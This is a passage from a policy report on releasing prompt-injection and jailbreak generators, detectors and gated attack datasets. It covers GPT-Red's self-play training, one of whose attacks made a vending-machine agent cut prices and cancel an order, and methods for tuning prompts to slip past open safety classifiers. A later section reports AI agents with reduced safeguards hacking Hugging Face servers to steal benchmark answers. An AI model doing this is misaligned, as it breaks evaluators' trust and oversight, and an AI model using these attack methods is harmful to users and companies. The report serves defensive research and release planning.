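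The delay also led Gokaslan and Cohen to publish a dataset similar to OpenAI's training data, a result OpenAI can't have wanted. They had to build the dataset, OpenWebText, because OpenAI had kept its own private. In 2023 people were still downloading OpenWebText nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). When a team withholds something that many people want, one of them may rebuild it and also publish the materials used to make it.

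By November, other developers had released larger language models than GPT-2. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 anyway, to give later developers an example of a complete staged release. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Clark answered that AI researchers would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that someone had to create them if there weren't any.

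In August 2019, OpenAI wrote that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, or a partner's findings, could change its release plans, but it didn't specify how bad the findings would have to be. A team that releases a generator in stages should write down beforehand what would make it stop. It could also let someone else choose who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" for this, partly so that testers needn't fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

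Staged release also depends on keeping the unreleased parts secret. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days (*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023)).

### Grover and the case for opening a generator

Grover, the fake-news generator from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute, appeared a few months after GPT-2. Its makers found that it could also act as a detector, telling its own articles from human-written news with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best rival detector. They published their code and the smaller versions, gave the largest version to more than 30 research teams that applied for it, and later released it to everyone.

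Rowan Zellers, one of the makers, defended the decision in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* with three arguments:

1. Grover and GPT-2 were not yet good enough to do much damage.
2. Serious attackers could easily build their own, since the largest Grover cost only $35,000 to train.
3. Researchers need the model itself to study attacks and build defences.

Zellers was probably right in 2019 that releasing Grover posed little danger. OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2, a comparable model. But he underrated the quality of Grover's writing. In his own team's tests, readers found its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. His argument that attackers would still need staff to keep the articles on message was stronger, though later models soon made that work easier. By then much better generators were available, so attackers had little use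 for Grover's weights, and the fact that they could not be withdrawn did no obvious harm.

The argument that others can replicate a withheld model has held up best. Several groups rebuilt GPT-2 within months, and by 2024 anyone could train its smallest version in 90 minutes for $20, as Willison (2024) reports. But easy replication also weakens the case for publishing, because well-funded defenders can train their own model too. If attackers can spend $35,000 on their own Grover, so can a social network that wants to detect Grover's articles. Free weights most help those who can't afford this, including petty fraudsters as well as university researchers. In 2019 the researchers probably gained more, since few fraudsters could have run the model. Solaiman and colleagues warned that an easy-to-use interface would change this. A team that publishes a generator with clear instructions and a simple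 interface can't assume that only experts will use it.

Zellers's third argument was half right. His team had concluded that the best defence against Grover was Grover itself, but OpenAI's 95% detector was built on RoBERTa, another developer's model that isn't designed to generate text. Solaiman and colleagues found that RoBERTa consistently beat a GPT-2 model of similar size at detecting GPT-2's text. Training the detector required plenty of GPT-2's output, which OpenAI could have published without the weights.

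Defenders need the weights to test what happens when an attacker alters the generator. Zellers reported that Grover recognised GPT-2's news articles with 96% accuracy without having been trained on them. When the Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing, Grover missed most of the resulting text. Grover still flagged a small percentage of it, with hardly any false alarms, which could be enough to expose an account that posts a lot. If a detector flags 2% of machine-written articles and 0.1% of genuine ones, an account with 500 machine-written articles would get about ten flags, while an account with 500 genuine articles would usually get none or one.

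The Middlebury researchers did this work under an agreement with OpenAI, before the largest GPT-2 was public, so Zellers's argument supports giving the weights to researchers, as his team had done from the start, more than giving them to everyone. He disliked that arrangement because checking applicants took time and his team had made up the rules itself. He also rejected letting researchers query the model without seeing its weights, because he expected this either to fail to stop misuse or to get in the way of research. He suggested that reviewers might one day vote on whether to release a model's weights, but seven years later authors still make most of these decisions themselves.

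Grover's 92% accuracy doesn't show how well a detector would do on text from a current model. In 2019, OpenAI thought that a detector in real use would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, and expected the task to get harder as models improved. Solaiman and colleagues recommended relying more on other signs, such as how fast an account posts and which other accounts share its IP address. In July 2023, OpenAI withdrew a public detector of AI-written text because it wasn't accurate enough. The defensive reason for releasing a text generator becomes weaker as machine-written text gets harder to recognise.

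Prompt injections may be easier to detect than fake articles. A well-written fake article can look exactly like a real one, but a prompt injection has to get a model to do something its user didn't ask for, and a detector can look for that however well the attacker writes. This makes the defensive case for releasing the Larkfield team's generator stronger than the case for releasing Grover.

### GPT-Red, a generator that OpenAI kept

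In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, which writes prompt injections, and published the training method without the weights. GPT-Red learned by self-play, meaning that it trained against opponents that were learning too. In outline, the process worked like this:

1. A defending model starts an ordinary task, such as answering a question from a set of emails.
2. GPT-Red may change one thing that an outsider could control, such as the text of an email, and can try out drafts before it submits one.
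3. GPT-Red earns a reward if the injection works. The defender earns one if it ignores the injection and finishes the task.
4. Both models update, and the process repeats with other tasks and other defenders.

As the defenders learned to resist familiar attacks, GPT-Red had to find others. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, so Wallace and colleagues used many defenders. They started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. The training took about as much computing as the equivalent stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

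OpenAI then reran a 2025 contest in which people had tried to attack AI agents with prompt injections. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human attackers in 13%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). Not all of that gap comes from GPT-Red's training as an attacker, since GPT-5.5, which had no such training, roughly matched the humans with a single attempt and did much better when it could test its drafts. Wallace and colleagues add that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't.

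OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the same contest, fewer than 4% of its attempts worked. This rate isn't comparable with the 84%, which is a share of scenarios rather than attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of working, an attacker who made 20 would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The result also depends heavily on the test. GPT-Red's attacks typed straight into the chat worked on GPT-5.6 only 0.05% of the time. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked on GPT-5.6 just under 23% of the time, compared with over 90% for an older GPT-5 model. Still, all these comparisons show a large improvement, and OpenAI found no loss in the model's other abilities.

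OpenAI says it keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that attackers can't get access to the malicious skills it trained into GPT-Red. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red isn't a product and that OpenAI won't release it. Publishing the method is consistent with withholding the model if few people can use the method, and Chris Choquette-Choo, one of the researchers, told reporters that training such an attacker was "not a trivial thing that someone could easily do". OpenAI doesn't mention that keeping the generator private also gives it a commercial advantage, because its own models benefit first.

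Withholding the weights seems right. GPT-Red found attacks that worked on every earlier GPT-5 model, and businesses often keep older models running. It also got a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut prices and cancel a customer's order. Anyone with the weights could have looked for similar weaknesses in thousands of other products.

Secrecy protects the individual attacks less well than it protects the generator. One of GPT-Red's best discoveries was a kind of injection that imitates the target model's own reasoning. It worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6. Researchers outside OpenAI found the same kind of attack at about the same time, so attackers may find it too.

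People who build on GPT-5.6 get the protection automatically, while everyone else gets a description of the method and a few printed examples. An outside team could train its own attacker, but it would probably be much weaker. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained a small open model to do this. The model's success rate rose from 34% to 85% on the kinds of attack it had trained for, but only from 21% to 29% on other kinds, where a version trained against a different target reached 38%. The targets were fairly small open models, which are easier to attack than the best commercial ones.

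OpenAI could do more for outsiders without releasing the weights. It could publish a sample of GPT-Red's output, as it did with GPT-2's in May 2019. This would be riskier than publishing the GPT-2 sample, because anyone can copy a working injection. OpenAI would first have to check which attacks still work on other companies' models and warn those companies. It would be safer to run GPT-Red against other developers' models at their request and send each developer its own results. Either option would help the makers of open-weight models, whose users can't rely on OpenAI's protection.

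### Releasing a generator with parts missing

Some researchers have looked for a position between Grover's and GPT-Red's. In *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) built malware that adapts to avoid detection, a generator that produces variants of it, and a detector that looks for unusual behaviour on a computer. Luo openly releases the entire detector, including its trained models and test data, but describes the malware only in general terms and withholds the raw records of its attacks.

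The generator is available without the code that would make its output a working attack. Luo removed that code instead of switching it off, which is much safer because nobody can restore it by changing a setting. A capable programmer could still write the missing code, so the protection depends on how hard that is. A team that releases a generator this way should ask someone outside the project to estimate how long writing that code would take.

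Luo treats the two sides differently on the grounds that the detector is hard to evade, because malware has to resemble normal activity in eight respects at once, whereas details of the malware would be easy to misuse. Luo's results partly undermine this argument. After four generations of competition, one variant completed its tasks in all three runs and the detector never caught it. An attacker who downloads the detector could try to repeat that process in private. The public files also include the settings of the variants, which might help someone who already has working malware.

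Withholding the malware also prevents outsiders from confirming two results. Luo reports that the detector caught the malware 93% of the time, with 3.84% false alarms, and that four widely used security products running together missed it completely. Outsiders can rerun the detector on a public collection of recorded attacks, on which Luo reports detection rates from 22% to 87% for different targets, with an average of 63%. A buyer should probably give more weight to the 63% than to the 93%, because outsiders can check it.

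Some academic teams publish more. With their paper *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) published the code for training a model to write jailbreaks. In their ethics statement, they promise "responsible-release practices for components that materially increase misuse risk" but don't identify any such component. The statement would be more useful if they had said what they held back, or why they thought nothing needed holding back.

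Their experiments also show that a generator can become more effective after its release. Hu and colleagues took an attacker model whose weights another team had published and trained it further during each attack. Against one open model, its success rate rose from 47% to 70% with the same number of attempts. A team that measures only what its generator can do today will underestimate how much publishing the weights would help attackers, since other people will improve the generator. Hu and colleagues' method needs the attacker's weights, so it wouldn't work on a generator available only through an API.

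Padmakumar and colleagues argue that access to attack tools does more good than harm because it helps developers make less vulnerable products. That is plausible, but they leave for future work whether their model's attacks are useful for training defences. The same question is open for many published generators. Before the Larkfield team releases its generator on defensive grounds, it should train one detector on the 16,000 injections and another on new attacks that the generator aims at the detector's current weaknesses. If the second detector catches no more attacks from other sources than the first, defenders don't need the generator.

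### Publishing the detector

In most projects, releasing the detector is safer than releasing the generator. A small company can use the detector straight away without collecting any attacks. Outsiders can also look for its weaknesses. In a student project, *Exploring Semantic Perturbations on Grover*, Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) altered news articles to see when Grover's detector would get them wrong, and found vulnerabilities for later versions to fix. But attackers can run the same tests and keep the results to themselves. When OpenAI published its GPT-2 detector, it acknowledged that this would make evasion easier.

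The argument came up again in October 2025, when OpenAI released two open-weight classifiers called gpt-oss-safeguard. They judge whether a message breaks rules that a company has written in ordinary language. Before this, a company that wanted its own classifier had to collect examples of forbidden content, and again whenever its rules changed.

In Nolan (2025), *OpenAI's new safety tools*, David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, warns that the release will make it easier to get past these classifiers and similar safeguards. Someone with the weights can use software to test hundreds of thousands of prompts until one gets through. Prompts found this way on open models sometimes work on closed models too, so the damage may extend beyond the companies that use the classifiers.

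Vasilios Mavroudis, of the Alan Turing Institute, accepts that there may be "short-term pain" but expects openness to produce stronger defences eventually. Robert Trager, of Oxford, argues that determined attackers will succeed anyway. His group accidentally found a method that got past the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. He still thinks open classifiers are worth having against less determined people.

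Trager's argument is persuasive for a company that has no detector. If a public detector stops 60% of attacks copied from the internet and 5% of attacks by people who have practised on their own copy of the detector, the company is better off with it in both cases. The public detector does less for a company that already has a similar private one, because attackers can now practise on something close to what that company uses. Mavroudis's prediction also depends on someone continuing to improve the public detector. Without updates, businesses may go on trusting it long after attackers have learned to beat it.

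Anyone can already send injections to a commercial assistant and see which ones work, but the company may notice and close the account, and the attacker usually learns only whether the attempt succeeded. With a private copy of the detector, the attacker can make a million attempts unobserved and see how close each one's score came to the threshold. The automated attack that Nasr and colleagues used on detectors relied on such scores. Someone could also train their own generator against a strong open detector, much as GPT-Red was trained against defending models.

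A company can reduce the danger by training the public detector further on its own data, so that attackers can't practise on the version it uses. The Larkfield team could measure how well this works before publishing anything. It would train two detectors from different base models on different attacks, and give a skilled colleague the weights of one. The colleague would write 200 injections that get past that detector, and the team would test them on the other. If it catches 150, companies that adapt the public detector will keep most of their protection. If it catches only 20, the two detectors share most of their weaknesses, and the team should warn the four companies before it publishes either detector.

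## Partial and gated releases, and how they fail

A team that doesn't publish its working attacks can still help defenders by publishing only its results, letting people test detectors on the attacks without seeing them, or giving copies to people it approves. Each option keeps some information from attackers, though sometimes much less than the team intends.

| Form of release | What a defender can still do | What it keeps from an attacker |
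|---|---|---|
| Aggregate results | Decide which weaknesses to fix first | The attacks, unless a model can rebuild them |
| Extracted features | Train a detector that uses those features | Anything ready to run or send |
| Disabled samples | Study the attacks and extract new features | Immediate use |
| Prompts without responses | Repeat the attacks on other models | The harmful answers |
| Delayed release | Everything, but later | The period when the attacks work best |
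| Private test set, run on request | Measure how well a detector does | The attacks |
| Gated download | Everything, once approved | Quick and anonymous access |
| Secure environment | Train and test detectors inside it | A copy of the whole dataset |

### Malware features and disabled malware

Malware researchers have released partial datasets for years. Copyright stops them from reposting most harmless programs, and a large collection of live malware endangers careless users. In 2018 Hyrum Anderson and Phil Roth, of the security company Endgame, published EMBER, a dataset that describes 1.1 million Windows programs without including any of them. For each program, it lists features such as its size and the system functions it uses, along with a hash, a short code that identifies the file. Anderson and Roth also published the code that extracts the features, so that people could use detectors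 trained on EMBER to check new programs.

EMBER can't be used to infect a computer, but it limits researchers to the features Anderson and Roth chose. Anyone who wants to try a different feature needs the original files. Researchers can use the hashes to find these files in commercial malware collections, so in practice the companies that sell access decide who gets them.

Two other security companies, Sophos and ReversingLabs, went further in December 2020. Their dataset, SOREL-20M, has features for about 20 million programs and also contains about 10 million malicious files, which Sophos altered so that they wouldn't run. Sophos accepted that a skilled attacker might find some use for them but argued that attackers had easier and cheaper sources of malware. That argument was reasonable because the files were already in circulation, but it would be a poor defence for releasing newly generated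 malware.

EMBER2024, which Robert Joyce and colleagues published in 2025, returned to releasing features without the files. It covers 3.2 million files of six types, including some malicious ones that antivirus products missed at first. Attackers would most like to study these missed files, so publishing only their features seems a good compromise.

Neither method works as well for text. A prompt's features are usually its embedding, a list of numbers that a language model calculates to represent the text. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), John Morris and colleagues recovered the exact text of 92% of passages about 25 words long from their embeddings. If the Larkfield team published embeddings of its prompt injections, a capable reader might recover many of the shorter ones.

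The team could disable an injection by replacing its harmful instruction with a harmless one, but an attacker could put a harmful one back within a minute. Restoring a disabled program takes more technical knowledge. Detectors can also learn to recognise the alteration instead of the attack, a dataset shortcut of the kind Fomin measured.

### Leaving out responses, names or the generator

*ClearHarm* left out the answers to its questions about weapons. *JBRL robustness eval* uses the same questions but includes successful jailbreaks and the answers they drew, so its makers gated it. They also gated a summary of how often each attacker succeeded against each model. That seems unnecessary, since most readers need only the success rates and an attacker can do little with them.

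Withholding responses makes a team's scoring hard to check. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* by taking their jailbreak prompts from public collections and releasing the models they tested, along with a label for how each model responded to each prompt. Anyone who doubts the labels can generate new responses and judge them. The models are tiny by current standards, so their answers are probably of little use to attackers. A team that tests commercial assistants can't release the models, so it would have to let a few outsiders read the responses instead.

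Detailed scores can also reveal more than a team intends. Chang and colleagues measured how often 150 small models failed to refuse each of 3,211 jailbreak prompts. The models came from 75 runs of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. The researchers could match every model to its pretraining run from its pattern of refusals alone, even after the later safety training had varied slightly. They were right 98% of the time with only 50 random prompts.

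Suppose the Larkfield team published a few hundred injections with the success rate of each against "Assistant A". A reader could run the same injections on several well-known models and, by comparing success rates, might work out which one Assistant A uses. Commercial assistants have extra filters that would make the match less clear, and nobody seems to have tried this on them. Still, publishing an average for each strategy would be safer than publishing a score for every injection. Heldt and colleagues reported average scores when some of the flaws they had studied were still unpatched. They also identified the software only by letters and withheld the test inputs.

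Sometimes a team withholds one part of a project and then publishes enough to rebuild it. In *Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells*, Trizna, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) used templates to generate over a million commands that make a hacked computer connect to its attacker and accept instructions. They released the commands with several trained detectors. The defensive benefit looks large. With one false alarm per 100,000 harmless commands, a detector trained on the generated commands caught 99.94% of the test attacks, while one trained on the standard versions caught 7%. The training and test attacks used different templates from the same list, so the detector might do worse on attacks that other people wrote.

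Trizna and colleagues say they release only detectors and do not explicitly provide tools for generating attacks. Yet they print their full list of templates and say the code for filling them in is in their public repository, so readers have most of what they need to build a generator. The techniques they worked from were already known to security specialists, so the extra danger is probably small, and withholding the tools would have achieved little.

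### Choosing which records to release, and when

0DIN, a Mozilla programme that collects jailbreaks and other flaws in AI models, decides record by record how much to publish. *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective* (Thal, 2026) describes a file that 0DIN updates every week. Most records give only the kind of flaw, the affected model, the person who found it and a summary of the risk. For a small set that has passed an extra review, 0DIN adds the prompts, the models' responses and patterns for detecting them. It plans to expand this set as more records pass.

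0DIN reviews the records but doesn't vet the people who download them, so a student in Lagos gets the same file on the same day as a large security company. This works well for jailbreaks that developers have mostly blocked, but the licence lets anyone republish the file, so 0DIN can't reverse a mistaken approval. The fuller records also include versions of each prompt written for different industries, such as medicine and finance. These help a hospital test its chatbot, but they also save attackers work. 0DIN could give those versions only to organisations that ask for them and publish the detection patterns more widely.

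Other teams restrict access for a set period. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, studied website fingerprinting on Tor, a network that hides which websites its users visit. In this attack, an observer guesses the site from the timing and direction of the encrypted traffic. The team recorded more than 800,000 samples of traffic, some from their own automated visits to chosen pages and the rest from real Tor users. They published the automated visits immediately for non-commercial use, but for the first year they are giving the real users' traffic only to researchers who sign a data use agreement.

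They restricted this traffic as a precaution to protect users, although they had never stored anyone's IP address or destination. The restriction also makes fingerprinting slightly harder for attackers, who need examples of ordinary traffic to avoid false alarms. When Shadbeh and colleagues increased the number of these examples from 2,000 to 20,000, false alarms fell from about 0.8% to 0.2%, while the share of visits caught stayed the same. An attacker who couldn't get the data would have to run part of the Tor network and record their own.

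A delay is easier to justify if the team has measured how quickly its data go out of date. The F1 score of one of the best fingerprinting models in the Tor study fell from 0.972 to 0.754 in six months, mainly because the web pages had changed. The automated visits, which were public from the start, therefore probably go out of date faster than the restricted traffic. A team should check that the part it is holding back loses value with time.

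When a developer replaces its model, rankings of jailbreaks become unreliable, but most of the jailbreaks still work. Chang and colleagues compared 91 jailbreak templates on different models. The best template for one model was still the best in 67% of comparisons when only the later training had changed, but in 27% after a new pretraining run. However, the prompts that most often broke one model broke a newly pretrained one only about 7% less often.

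Permanent secrecy can also keep researchers from explaining conflicting results. Giovanni Cherubin's team and, later, Shadbeh and colleagues both studied real Tor traffic. Cherubin's team found fingerprinting effective only against small sets of websites, while Shadbeh and colleagues found it much more effective. They suggest three possible reasons for the difference but can't tell which matters most, because Cherubin's team can't share its data for privacy reasons. People who rely on Tor for their safety would benefit from knowing which result is closer to the truth.

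### Letting people use attacks they can't keep

A private test lets developers measure their detectors without seeing the attacks, but only if the testers run the detectors on their own computers. If a company offers its detector only as an online service, every test sends the attacks to that company's servers, where it can save them and train on them. The Larkfield team has in effect already shown all 20,000 injections to the companies it tested.

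Repeated testing also makes scores less reliable. If a company submits 20 versions of a detector that would each catch 60% of attacks in the long run, and the versions make different mistakes, the luckiest version should score about 65% on a test of 400 attacks. The company could then advertise that figure. The team could prevent most of this by allowing each company two or three tests a year and publishing all the results.

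Unlike a private test, a secure environment like the one Bloomfield and colleagues propose for virus data can supply training data. In the strictest version, researchers don't see the data. Users of OpenSAFELY, a British system for analysing health records, for example, write programs with dummy data, and the system then runs the programs on the real records.

For attack texts, only the strict version is worth having. A patient database is useful because of its size, and nobody could copy much of it by hand, whereas a single prompt injection may be useful by itself and short enough to write on paper. Staff would also have to stop anyone taking out a generator trained on the attacks, since it could produce more of them elsewhere. A detector is safer to take out, although its owner could still use it to practise evasion.

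Such an environment needs powerful computers and people to check the output. This expense makes sense for an attack dataset that would be very dangerous if it leaked. A university team with ordinary jailbreaks would do better to run a private test.

### What happens at the gate

Most gated attack datasets use something much simpler, often the access form on Hugging Face. Owners can have the site approve everyone who fills in the form, or they can review each request themselves. *JBRL robustness eval* asks applicants for their contact details and a promise to use the data only to evaluate and improve model safety, and it doesn't mention any review. A form like this gives the owner a list of names and discourages casual visitors, but it won't stop anyone willing to lie.

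*JailbreakQR* has stricter written rules. Its form asks for an institutional email address and an ORCID iD, a number that identifies a researcher. Applicants who lack one of these can enter "PLACEHOLDER", but the rules say that the owners will reject anyone who lacks both, so someone has to read the forms to enforce this. Even then, an ORCID iD is weak evidence, because anyone can register for one free. Checking that the iD belongs to the applicant and lists real publications would take a few minutes and be far more informative.

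The agreement for *JailbreakQR* bans commercial use, harmful use and unauthorised redistribution. These terms probably have some effect on university researchers, who have employers and reputations to consider. They have little effect on someone who signed with a false name, and none on someone who finds a copy elsewhere without signing. The ban on commercial use also excludes many companies that make detectors, unless the owners give them permission.

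*JailbreakQR* doesn't let rejected applicants apply again. This saves the owners time, but a student who makes an honest mistake on the form loses access permanently, and a dishonest applicant can get around the rule by opening another account. A small team could at least explain its rejections, as IBBIS does, allow applicants one correction, and name a colleague outside the project to hear complaints.

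After a leak, the owner can use logs to see who asked for the files and when, but not what happened to the files after the download. In a secure environment, the owner can also record which files people opened and what they ran.

No owner of a gated attack dataset seems to have published approval rates, so it is hard to say whether these gates are too loose or too tight. The closest evidence comes from medicine. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) asked for the data behind 1,792 papers that offered it on request, and received it for only about 7%. Many of the researchers they emailed presumably never read the message. When access depends on one busy researcher, requests can easily go unanswered, particularly after that researcher changes jobs. Owners could avoid this by appointing a second reviewer and publishing the number of requests, approvals and refusals each year, along with the typical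 waiting time.

### How copies get out

Anyone given access to gated files can repost them publicly. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied, and about a week later somebody posted them on 4chan, an anonymous forum. People noticed at once because so many wanted the model. But if someone reposted a few hundred jailbreaks from a gated dataset, its owners might never find out. Nobody appears to have counted how often this happens.

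The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) for security companies provides better evidence. Members receive details of flaws in Microsoft's products, usually about two weeks before the patches come out, and use the time to prepare defences for their customers. They sign non-disclosure agreements (Paganini, 2025, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*).

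In March 2012, code that attacked a newly patched Windows flaw appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised his own test data in the code, so it had come from someone who had seen his report. In *MAPP Update* (2012), Microsoft named a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, as the source of the leak and said it had removed the firm from the programme.

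Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported that Microsoft was investigating another possible leak in July 2025. This time nobody had found such a clear trace. A researcher had shown a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software at a hacking contest in May. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* reported that Microsoft notified members on June 24, July 3 and July 7, and that attacks began on July 7. Microsoft didn't announce the flaws publicly until July 8. Dustin Childs, whose team at Trend Micro runs the contest, concluded that "a leak happened here somewhere".

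The dates are suspicious, but they don't prove that a member leaked the details. The attackers may have found the flaw themselves, perhaps after hearing about the demonstration in May. Microsoft hasn't published a finding that settles the question. A leak also wouldn't fully explain why more than 400 servers were hijacked, because the first patches were incomplete. Paganini reports that the final ones arrived only on July 21.

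Microsoft has limited early notifications about security flaws for program members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). It now gives these members general information six hours before it releases the patches and never sends them working exploit code. These limits are sensible because a company can't keep the promise of secrecy in a data use agreement if the law requires disclosure. A team with a gated dataset should ask applicants whether a government, an employer or a funder could demand the files.

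Owners can also make leaks easier to trace by planting the kind of evidence that Auriemma found by luck. Suppose the Larkfield team added 200 harmless decoys to its dataset and gave each of 40 recipients a different random half of them. If 5% of someone's copy appeared online, it would contain about five decoys. Any other recipient would have a 1 in 32 chance of having all five, so the team could expect to narrow the search to about two people. Two recipients who compared their copies could find and remove many of the decoys, but most leakers are probably less careful.

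Private data can leak even if every recipient keeps to the agreement. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face's servers while looking for answers to a benchmark. According to Heldt and colleagues, the agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected the intrusion itself, largely with the help of AI, and that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (passwords or keys for its services).

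This incident is particularly worrying for owners of private test sets, because the intruders were AI agents trying to do well on a test. As models get better at hacking, owners will have to assume that a model under test may try to steal the answers. Keeping the test on a computer with no internet connection would help a lot. For gated downloads, owners could encrypt the files before uploading them and send the key separately, so a break-in at the hosting site would expose only unreadable data.

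### Whom gates exclude

Gates on attack datasets favour people at well-known institutions, as gates on biological tools do. A researcher who works under a pseudonym may be unable to prove who they are. Small companies can also lose out, though they often need attack data more than large companies, which can generate their own.

Cost can also exclude researchers. Those who need the original programs behind EMBER may have to pay a commercial supplier, and those with little money are also the least able to build a substitute. Microsoft's country rule excludes every company in the countries concerned, including those that have never leaked anything, and their customers run the same vulnerable software as everyone else. Microsoft may have had no better option, but those customers get six hours of preparation while others can get two weeks.

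One remedy is to accept more kinds of evidence, as *JailbreakQR* does by taking an ORCID iD in place of an institutional address. But a check that an honest outsider can pass easily is usually easy for a dishonest one too. Evidence that takes years to build up is better. A pseudonymous researcher could point to flaws that companies have credited to that pseudonym. A newcomer could ask an approved user to vouch for them, and that user should lose access if the newcomer leaks the data, to discourage careless recommendations.

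Bloomfield and colleagues want deadlines and appeals for access requests to biological data, and a small team could offer both without much work. It could promise an answer within two weeks and have a second person reread every refusal with the applicant's name and institution hidden. If the second reader would have approved many of the refused requests, the first was probably judging applicants by their employers.

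Gating less of the dataset is often fairer. If 400 injections are open to everyone and anyone can submit a detector for a private test, an independent researcher who can't get the other 19,600 loses much less. For jailbreaks that obtain real help with weapons, access should stay tightly restricted even though this will exclude some honest people, because few of them need the model's answers and a single leak could do great harm.

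### Watching a release and trying to withdraw it

A team should decide before publication what it will monitor and what would make it change course. Download counts are the easiest figure to get and among the least useful. *JBRL robustness eval* had ten downloads in one month, which could mean ten researchers or one person with an unreliable connection. The following checks would tell the team more:

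- Does an exact search for a few distinctive sentences, or for the decoys, find copies outside the gate?
- How many of the attacks still work on current products, including ones released since publication?
- Have companies seen the attacks, or close variants of them, in real traffic?
- Have developers used the data to train or test detectors, and did detection of attacks from other sources improve?
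- Can a new open model now rebuild the withheld part from the published part?

The team can't see real traffic, so it has to arrange the third check with companies in advance. A company that searches only for exact copies could miss attacks taken from the dataset, because an attacker with a language model can reword an injection in seconds. Searching for the strategy instead would catch more of these attacks, but it would also pick up attackers who had never seen the dataset. Comparing the rates before and after publication would help to separate the two groups. If injections of one kind made up 2% of a company's detected attacks in the three months before publication and 10% in the three months after, the dataset would be a likely cause, especially if other kinds hadn't increased.

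Good results from a partial release can justify releasing more, but bad results are harder to act on, because withdrawing a dataset mostly affects people who choose to comply. Two image datasets used for recognising faces and people, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, were taken offline in 2019 after criticism that they included people without their consent. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan found that copies and altered versions remained available and researchers kept using them.

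An attack dataset would probably be at least as hard to recall, since criminals have no reason to delete their copies when the publisher withdraws it. Announcing that the attacks are too dangerous to share may also lead more people to look for them.

Withdrawing a dataset is still right if it contains personal details or illegal material, and it can slow down people who would have taken the files only because they were convenient. Withdrawal is somewhat more effective for a gated dataset, since the team can ask every recipient to confirm that they have deleted their copies. When a company reports that people are using the attacks, however, the team should tell the other affected companies before it removes anything. It should also send them the attacks that still work and help them test their fixes, because attackers who already have copies can keep using those attacks until the companies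 block them.

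## Three release decisions worked through with numbers

After a team estimates how much its dataset would improve detection and how much it would help attackers, it still has to weigh the two. It can do this by calculating how large a rise in attacks a given improvement in detection would offset. The inputs below are illustrative because nobody has measured most of them for any attack dataset.

### The break-even point

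The expected yearly loss from a kind of attack is the number of attempts times the success rate times the average damage from a success. Suppose publishing a dataset raises the number of attempts by a fraction *a*, cuts the success rate by a fraction *d* and doesn't change the average damage. Publication then multiplies expected loss by (1 + *a*)(1 - *d*). If attempts rise from 1,000 to 1,200 and the success rate falls from 10% to 9%, *a* is 20% and *d* is 10%. Successful attacks rise from 100 to 108, so the multiplier is 1.08.

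Publication lowers the loss only if the multiplier is below 1, which requires *a* to be less than *d*/(1 - *d*). The rise in attempts must therefore stay below about 11% if *d* is 10%, and below 25% if *d* is 20%.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds its estimates from similar factors. It distinguishes "volume uplift" (more attacks) from "efficacy uplift" (a better chance that each attack succeeds). A published dataset can cause both, because someone who copies a proven attack will succeed more often than someone who invents one. So *d* has to be a net figure. If better detectors cut the success rate by 20% but better attack material raises it by 10%, the net fall is 12%, and the tolerable rise in attempts drops from 25% to about 14%.

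The success rate of attacks can fall without defences improving. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed, then publication attracts novices who succeed in ten of another 500 attempts. The success rate falls from 10% to 7.3%, yet there are ten more victims. Something similar happened after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that the share of the firms' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws didn't change relative to other large firms. The Glasswing firms had disclosed many more flaws that nobody was attacking.

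### Adding delay and gates

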